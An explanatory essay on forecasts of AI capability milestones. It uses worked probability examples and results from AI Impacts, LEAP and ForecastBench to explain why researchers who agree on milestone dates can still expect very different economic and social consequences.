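# What researchers expect of the wider world when AI reaches a capability milestone, and why they disagree

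## What a milestone forecast leaves unsaid

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often predict when AI will reach a milestone, meaning a stated level of capability whose arrival people can date. Many milestones are results on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around the predicted dates. But a date for a benchmark result leaves open how many firms will use AI that year, how fast the economy will be growing, what robots will be able to do, and how the public and politicians will have reacted. These are the milestone's surrounding conditions, meaning the state of technology, the economy and society when an AI system reaches it.

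Two researchers, Anna and Ben, might both expect an AI system to match human experts on a hard test of research skill in about 2030. Anna expects that by then software will already do much of the work in offices and governments will be arguing over how to support the people it replaced, while Ben expects life to be much as it is now, except that people can buy a better AI research assistant. In a survey that covered only the date, they would appear to agree.

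Real forecasters disagree in much the same way. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that someone who expects advanced AI to come late need not expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, because they may think the scores are a poor guide to progress. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities then surge. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) was around 2031. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work. AGI and the full automation of remote work are different milestones, so the gap between the dates is only a rough measure of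 how much the two men disagree.

### Scores and what surrounds them

Human-level performance on a benchmark means a score equal to a stated human baseline, so its meaning depends on which humans set that baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several examples. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the baseline is the score of experts. In a comparison on difficult medical diagnoses, it is the score of generalist physicians who worked without a search engine. For TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks, the baseline is 100 per cent because the designers chose tasks that people routinely complete. "Human level" is therefore a different standard on each test, and the paper warns against comparing scores across them.

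Baselines also go out of date. ForecastBench, a benchmark of accuracy in predicting events, compares AI systems with a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this is "a snapshot, not a live competitor". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how this comparison is judged.

Superforecasters are people with a documented record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute working paper, one way to qualify is high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, an online tournament of geopolitical questions. The paper cites research that found superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. That record concerns geopolitics, and their accuracy has not carried over well to AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.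 Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

A benchmark stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the top score was about 44 per cent in 2020. By 2024 several models scored over 86 per cent, while human experts score roughly 90 per cent.

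Forecasts of benchmark scores can be close to the actual results. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which 1 is the human expert baseline, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They did worse on a cybersecurity benchmark, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

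The same people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6 per cent did. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that a corrected one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Forecasters also had better data on benchmarks than on social effects. One year's results from one self-selected group are not conclusive, but they show that people can predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge AI's revenue and how much it worries the public.

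### Capability, deployment and social change

Some disputes over dates end once each side says which event it means. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages. Capability existence begins when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when that ability is part of widely used products or workflows but has not yet had broad social effects. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

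Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, and economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. In one survey, the median date AI researchers gave was 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour. The distinction between a capability and its effects may also explain part of that gap.

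The time between the stages depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms and households. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this precedent applies neatly to AI. Companies can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help firms install it. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that sign-ups are the wrong measure, because economic change depends on how deeply people and firms use a technology.

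Some disagreement remains even when researchers name the stage they mean. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Anna and Ben could agree on every definition and still disagree about how much follows from a capability once it exists.

### The arithmetic of a milestone

A short formula separates what the two researchers share from what divides them. Let M be the milestone, a system that matches human experts on the test by the end of 2030. Let W be an economic change, for instance the loss of one office job in ten by the end of 2033. Then:

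P(W) = P(M) × P(W|M) + P(not M) × P(W|not M)

P(M) is the probability of the milestone. P(W|M), "the probability of W given M", is a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing assuming another has happened. P(W) is an unconditional forecast, which considers every possibility, weighted by its probability.

Both researchers put P(M) at 0.6 and the probability of W without the milestone at 0.05. They differ only on P(W|M), which is 0.5 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben. Anna's unconditional forecast for W is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.32. Ben's is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

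| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the milestone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Probability of W if it happens | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Probability of W if it does not | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unconditional probability of W | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Movement when the milestone happens | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Movement if 2030 ends without it | −0.27 | −0.03 |

When an AI system passes the test, Anna's probability of W rises from 0.32 to 0.50 and Ben's from 0.08 to 0.10, so the result is major economic news for Anna but hardly news for Ben. The size of the change equals P(not M) multiplied by the difference between P(W|M) and P(W|not M). It is large for people who doubted that the milestone would come and who also think W is much more likely with it than without it. The arrival of M also widens the gap between Anna and Ben from 0.24 to 0.40, even though the probability of M was the one thing they had agreed on.

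An unconditional forecast can mislead in the opposite way, by making people who disagree look alike. Carla thinks the milestone very unlikely, at one in fifteen, but agrees with Anna about what it would bring. Her probability for W is 0.08, the same as Ben's. If the milestone arrives, her probability will rise to 0.5, while his will stay low. Their economic forecasts alone would not show this difference, which is a good reason for surveys to ask economists to forecast growth and employment assuming rapid AI progress. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, but mainly about how AI progress would change under different policies.

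### What else changes when one supposes a milestone

P(W|M) doesn't specify when the world is to be assessed, and expectations for the day a milestone arrives can differ sharply from expectations for what follows. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view, on which weaker AI systems will already have transformed the economy before any system reaches human level. On the rival view, AI systems automate AI research inside a few laboratories and improve very quickly before they are widely deployed. Someone who holds the gradual view expects the world to be visibly different on the day of the milestone, while someone who holds the rapid view may expect it to look ordinary then and change drastically afterward. If asked about the world ten years later, the two might give much the same answer.

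In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asks his readers what they had expected the moment when AI beats people at prediction to look like. He suggests that in practice it looks like AI systems making large profits on prediction markets. His evidence for the profits includes what company founders told him. He then asks, as a separate question, what happens next.

The date of a milestone also affects what kind of world it arrives in. A system that passes the test in 2027 enters a world with roughly the robots, laws, power grids and office routines of 2026. If no system passes until 2045, all of these will have had eighteen more years to change. An early arrival is also evidence about why it happened. In Sarma and colleagues' scheme, people who expect AGI by the early 2030s tend to assume that present methods need only modest improvements and that AI will be adopted quickly.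 People who expect it in the 2050s or later assume that deep learning, the basis of current AI, will run into fundamental limits and that researchers will need a new approach.

Two people may therefore give different conditional forecasts only because they have different dates in mind. Suppose both put the chance of capable household robots at 10 per cent if the milestone comes in 2027 and 60 per cent if it comes in 2045, and that for simplicity these are the only two possible dates. Someone who thinks 2027 is 80 per cent likely will put the chance of such robots, given the milestone, at 20 per cent, while someone who thinks 2045 is 80 per cent likely will put it at 50 per cent. They would give the same answer if the question fixed the year.

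A milestone forecast may not specify whether the milestone would cause the predicted outcome or only be evidence for it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the difference with an election. A forecaster might say in 2025 that if the Democrats win in 2026, the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027. This can be true even if a Democratic victory does the economy no harm, because a bad economy under a Republican president could help the Democrats win and then continue.

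Benchmark results are an extreme case of this, because a score has almost no effect itself. If the laboratory had never run the test, the same system would exist and the same firms would buy it. Anna's probability rises to 0.5 because the score is evidence of the money and computing power behind the system, and of the further abilities it probably has. AI capabilities tend to advance together. Astral Codex Ten reports that this is why some forecasting experts regard the repeated underestimates of AI between 2022 and 2026 as one large correlated error. An early milestone is therefore a reason to expect other milestones early, whether or not it helps cause them.

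To better estimate the milestone's causal effect, a forecaster would have to hold related conditions fixed and vary only the milestone. This quickly becomes laborious, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. An official preparing for the year the milestone arrives needs the conditional forecast, which includes the effects of those related conditions, but one considering whether to delay the milestone needs the causal effect, which could be much smaller.

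### The order of milestones

Much of what people expect of the world at a milestone depends on what they expect to happen before it. Suppose Anna believes that passing the research test requires general ability, meaning planning, judgement and the ability to learn on the job. A system with those abilities could also do most office work, so she expects much other work to be automated before any system passes. Ben believes the test is narrow because its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback. He thinks a system might pass without being able to hold down a job, so he expects little other work to have been automated by then.

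They dispute the test's construct validity, meaning how far it measures the ability people take it to measure. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about RE-Bench, whose tasks are much cleaner than real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. There is a similar disagreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, where two groups of authors both see a gap between scores and real-world usefulness but disagree about its size.

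People also use the expected order to revise their forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he had doubted that language models could match the best human forecasters, partly because the models seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. He dropped that objection after they solved important open problems in mathematics. This inference depends on the assumption that mathematical insight and judgement about world events draw on a common ability. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, also had more direct evidence, as AI systems held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition still under way.

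If events happen in an unexpected order, that is evidence about the test itself. Suppose someone gives even odds to Ben's view of the test and to Anna's, which is that passing requires general ability. On Anna's view there is a 0.8 chance that much office work is already automated when a system first passes, compared with 0.1 on Ben's. If a system then passes and offices look much as before, the probability that the test required general ability falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.18. The size of the fall depends on how quickly firms would have put such a system to work. If slow adoption makes Anna's figure 0.5 instead of 0.8, the probability falls only to about 0.36, and Anna can still reasonably maintain that the test was a good one and that office automation is late.

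## Every task or every job: two milestones in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do everything that people do. For its third survey, in October 2023, it recruited 2,778 researchers who had recently published peer-reviewed work at one of six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, October 2025) reports that respondents' answers depended heavily on whether the question mentioned tasks or jobs.

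The milestone for tasks, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The milestone for jobs, full automation of labour (FAOL), is reached when "machines could be built" to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

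Each respondent gave three estimates, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50 per cent in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for FAOL. In the previous survey, in summer 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Individual answers varied widely. In every survey up to 2023, for example, people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

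AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the newest results, from a survey run in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, gives the even-odds dates as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years | Wait for FAOL divided by wait for HLMI |
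|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 4.1 |

Since 2022, the number of years between the expected dates for HLMI and FAOL has almost halved. But the waits for both have shortened by similar proportions, so respondents in 2024 still put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI.

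### Why the two dates should be close

A job is made up of tasks, or is one complex task, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, and in any given year its probability should be at least as high. The 2023 answers are inconsistent with this. HLMI reaches a probability of 10 per cent in 2027, ten years before FAOL does, and 50 per cent in 2047, whereas FAOL does not reach 50 per cent until 2116.

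Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views on average, and the gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know its cause, and Portfolio reports that the cause was still unclear after the fourth survey.

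### Framing, hard jobs and deployment

Small changes in the format of a question can change these dates a lot. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. The other half gave its probability by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the date with a 50 per cent chance was 17 years away among people who named years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. This suggests that respondents do not hold firm views about the dates. The difference in format cannot explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions came in both formats.

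Other differences between the questions might explain more. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who answered the FAOL question could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research, any of which would make their dates later. But to add 69 years, they would have to think such a disruption very likely and very long-lasting.

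The FAOL question also came at the end of a sequence. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just answered 2110 for the last occupation can hardly answer 2050 for FAOL. Respondents who got the HLMI question were not asked to think of the hardest task first.

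If this is the main cause, the later date may be the more considered one. Respondents asked about "every task" may think of tasks like those the survey lists elsewhere, such as folding laundry, transcribing speech or fine-tuning a language model. They could easily overlook a hospital ward manager's decision about which of twenty tasks to do first, although strictly that is a task too. They would then be making the assumption that Ben suspects in the research test, that a system which can do the separate pieces of a job can do the job.

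Another result from the 2023 survey weakly supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. The support is weak because a single area of AI should reach human level before AI as a whole does so in all human work.

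The FAOL question, like the HLMI question, asks when machines "could be built" and tells respondents to think of feasibility, not adoption. Respondents were therefore not asked to predict when firms would actually replace their workers, although Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as a milestone that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". So the gap between 2047 and 2116 does not measure the time between a capability and its deployment.

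Some respondents may still have ignored the instruction, since "full automation of labour" sounds like an economic event. If so, they had a very long delay in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread through most jobs for which they were invaluable. Replacing every worker would take longer than replacing half of those in offices, but 69 years is much longer than either figure.

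The dates are also hard to explain by a simple delay. If respondents had added a fixed number of years for deployment, FAOL would trail HLMI by that number at every level of probability, but it trails by 10 years at the 10 per cent level and by 69 years at the 50 per cent level. A delay could produce this only if its length were very uncertain. The ratio between the two waits is much steadier. The wait for FAOL is 3.5 times as long as the wait for HLMI at the 10 per cent level and 3.9 times as long at the 50 per cent level. This suggests that people who answered the FAOL question thought the whole problem was harder.

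The sequence of occupation questions seems the most plausible single cause of the gap, although the evidence is indirect. AI Impacts could test this by giving the same sequence to a random half of the people who answer the HLMI question. If their dates moved most of the way towards those for FAOL, the sequence would explain most of the gap.

### What researchers expect after HLMI

It is therefore unclear what respondents picture when they suppose that HLMI exists, and this affects how to interpret their forecasts of what would follow. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after thirty.

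In a separate question, respondents assessed the argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements feed back into further progress. According to the argument, this could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022 and 2023 the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. In the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29 per cent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

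A 20 per cent chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years seems low once machines can do all research better and more cheaply than people. Respondents could give that answer while expecting very different worlds when HLMI arrives. One might think that experiments, factories and regulators would hold progress back whatever the machines could do. Another might expect progress to have sped up well before HLMI, so that less of the speed-up would come afterwards. A third might picture machines that have mastered well-defined tasks but still cannot do most jobs.

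The survey may also underrepresent people who expect a fast speed-up. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth. With so few interviews, this can only suggest the direction of any bias.

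AI Impacts also asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity in the long run. Each person divided 100 per cent among five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 respondents:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
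| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Researchers disagree with one another, and many are also uncertain themselves. Grace and colleagues found that 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Of the 68 per cent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

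Other questions asked directly about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, without first supposing HLMI. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. If HLMI is the main source of the danger, supposing that it exists should raise the probability, so wording probably affects these answers too. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the median answer to the most general of the direct questions was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was about 18 per cent.

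Asked about the next thirty years, respondents worried more about how people would use AI than about AI having the wrong goals. In 2024, 83 per cent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI system whose developers had set its goals wrongly. Grace and colleagues point out that people may rate a scenario as concerning because they think it likely or because they think it would be disastrous. The ratings are therefore not forecasts of what society will look like.

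### An AGI question that includes a price

The Forecasting Research Institute included a cost limit in its own milestone. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

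For this question, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The milestone arrives when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

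The expert date of 2050 looks close to the researchers' 2047 or 2042 for HLMI, but it is a conditional forecast, and the HLMI dates do not suppose that HLMI arrives by 2100. Multiplying the panel's medians gives a rough unconditional forecast:

P(AGI by 2039) = 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

P(AGI by 2065) = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

This calculation puts the even-odds date in the late 2050s, well after the date for HLMI. Yet LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects, because it excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel recognise it, which could explain a few years of the difference. The rest is probably due to differences in who was surveyed and how the questions were worded.

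The cost limit also affects what the milestone would mean for the economy. Suppose a professional charges $80 for an hour's work. To count as HLMI, a machine must do the same work better and for less than $80, so an employer has an obvious reason to use it. LEAP's AGI could cost up to $400. That limit excludes an enormously expensive laboratory demonstration, but at $400 an employer would replace the professional only where speed or quality was worth the extra money. AGI in LEAP's sense could therefore arrive while most office workers still had their jobs.

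LEAP also asked about AI's importance to society, separately from AGI, using the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting, devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans.

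Experts gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI will be at level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. The superforecasters' figures were similar, at 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent. Both groups had raised their forecasts since summer 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The average for members of the public, whom LEAP also surveys, rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

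The experts' forecasts imply that AI could transform society before the panel would call it AGI. They give a 35 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived by 2039. That leaves at least a 15 per cent chance that AI has that much effect without AGI. The comparison is rough, because it compares an average with a product of medians, but it fits the gradual view that weaker systems will change the economy first. It also fits the demanding definition of AGI, which a system could fail to meet in a few occupations even after transforming most of them.

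Experts and superforecasters thus agree closely about when AGI will arrive and how important AI will be by 2040, but less about how it will affect daily life. When LEAP asked about AI's effects on people in the United States over the next twenty years, 68.4 per cent of experts expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9 per cent of superforecasters. The experts were much closer to the public on this question, since 66.7 per cent of the public expected the same.

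## Beating the best human forecasters: an expected date and a disputed meaning

In the fifth wave of the LEAP panel, published on 23 February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. This milestone has a more exact test than LEAP's version of AGI, which arrives when most of the panel agrees that it has.

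The superforecasters, whose own skill was at stake, gave the earliest date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which quotes from the institute's full report, shows that some of them had a low opinion of the test, so the early date may not mean that they were the most impressed by AI.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 new yes-or-no questions, half of them "dataset" questions and half "market" questions. Software writes the dataset questions from templates, using regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. One in September 2025 was whether riots in the Philippines would exceed their recent average. Market questions come from websites where people bet on or estimate the chances of events, such as a human landing on Mars by 2030. Epoch AI points out that the answers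 can't be in any model's training data, because the events haven't happened yet.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured accuracy with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80 per cent chance each, and eight of them happen. Those eight score 0.04 each and the other two score 0.64 each, so her average is 0.16. If she had said 60 per cent every time, or 100 per cent, her average would have been 0.20.

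The superforecasters and the newest models have answered different questions, so raw scores would favour whoever had the easier ones. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe an adjustment for difficulty. On market questions in the main ranking, the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70 per cent chance, the market gives it 60, and it happens. Her score is 0.09 and the market's is 0.16, so her adjusted score is −0.07. A second forecaster gives another event a 90 per cent chance, the market gives it 95, and it also happens. His raw score of 0.01 is better than hers, but his adjusted score is worse, at +0.0075, because the market did better than he did. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty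 from the forecasts people and AI systems made on them.

The human baseline dates from July 2024, when Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The baseline is their median forecast on each question, from about eight people on average. Its score was 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model.

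By October 2025 the best model had an adjusted score of 0.101, where lower is better, and the superforecasters had 0.081. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was earlier than the other groups' dates but later than the trend's.

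### What the early date meant

According to the institute's report, respondents disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many noted that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as those about weather, sport or finance, but struggles with geopolitical questions, where data are sparse and much depends on context. Others thought AI could look better than it was because the human baseline was old, many of the questions were data-heavy, and AI systems made repeated attempts.

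The first objection matters because each kind of question counts for half of the overall score. In 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.118 on dataset questions and 0.074 on market questions, an average of 0.096. An AI system that scored 0.090 on dataset questions and 0.095 on market questions would average 0.0925 and win overall, despite being clearly worse on the market questions, which call for more judgement.

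Repeated attempts make it more likely that some system will beat the superforecasters, because scores depend partly on luck. Suppose twenty systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, but each has a 3 per cent chance of scoring above them. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. The real figure would be lower, since systems that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together. The institute waits 50 days before it ranks a new system on the main leaderboard, which removes some of the effect of luck.

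Someone who gives an early date may therefore expect rapid progress in machine judgement, or may think the test is easy to pass without such progress. A late date is just as ambiguous. One superforecaster in the survey thought the test would be hard to pass because the last part of the improvement would require excellent calibration and knowing when not to be confident. That person could think highly of AI and still expect the milestone to come late.

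Good Judgment doesn't report how many of the superforecasters who said 2028 were doubters. It claims that "many" respondents with early dates thought the result would mean little, but it quotes only a few. It also sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that interpretation. Some superforecasters may have given an early date only because they follow the leaderboard closely and knew how small the gap had become.

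Bastani and colleagues, who created the benchmark, make a good case for taking the result seriously. They argue that forecasting is a useful proxy for general intelligence because accurate forecasts require a person or a machine to gather data, reason about causes, think in probabilities and combine information. They also argue that forecasting is valuable in itself, since businesses and individuals constantly rely on predictions. They acknowledge that yes-or-no questions cover only part of the skill.

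The test favours the humans in some ways. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought it a bit unfair to compare a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Good Judgment, however, thinks the crowd was too weak. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, it objects that the participants had too many questions and too little time, did not work in teams and could not update their forecasts as news came in. The complaint about teams is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues describe a discussion stage. But a basic Good Judgment project uses at least sixteen superforecasters per question, twice the benchmark's average.

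### Two people who both say 2028

Suppose Dana and Emil both answered 2028 in the LEAP survey but, like Anna and Ben, disagree about the test's construct validity. Dana accepts the benchmark paper's claim that forecasting draws on general abilities. She expects a system that beats the superforecasters to have better judgement than most professional analysts, and banks, ministries and newspapers to replace many of their analysts with it soon afterwards. Emil expects the system to win through its forecasts of share prices and temperatures. He thinks the same organisations will keep asking people about wars and elections, and that little will change.

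Better results on market questions should bring Emil closer to Dana's view of the test. But he might still expect little to change, because better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that governments already adopt policies that no expert really supports, and he doubts that one more expert opinion would make much difference just because it came from a machine.

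He does expect cheap forecasts to change who uses them, even if AI gets no better than the best people. He asked one system for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and the answer took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. If most of the new forecasts answer questions that nobody would have paid an analyst to study, Dana could be right that organisations will use machine forecasts widely but wrong that they will need fewer analysts.

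Alexander expects much larger changes if AI becomes far better at forecasting than the best people, starting with the replacement of human stock analysts. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't outperform them by that much in geopolitics. They think trained people already predict events such as elections nearly as accurately as chance allows. AI could match the superforecasters without settling this dispute, since both sides accept that this could happen. Alexander thinks the next year or two should show whether AI keeps improving past that level.

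### Parity in 2026

AI caught up sooner than any of the survey's three groups had expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain the difference. The institute says the results fit parity better than a win for AI, and warns that the comparison with the 2024 baseline becomes less reliable over time.

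The order in which AI caught up is some evidence against Emil. AI matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, as he would have predicted, but by July Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions. Good Judgment replied that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also complained that the institute had not addressed the copying of market prices. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts were almost identical to the market prices in its instructions, with a correlation of 0.994.

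In *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of ForecastBench data, Dominus (2026) calculated how well a forecaster would score by copying market prices. On the benchmark's current scale, always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. On 11 August, Cassi's system had 76.6 on market questions, and the superforecasters, who had also seen market prices, had 75.6. Repeating the price given in the instructions would have scored about 70.9, and copying the later price on the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.3, so copying alone cannot explain Cassi's score.

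Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better once he allowed for the number of entries. Tested on their own, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market. But about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so traders were already nearly certain of the outcomes. A one-point lead on such questions is weak evidence about judgement in uncertain situations.

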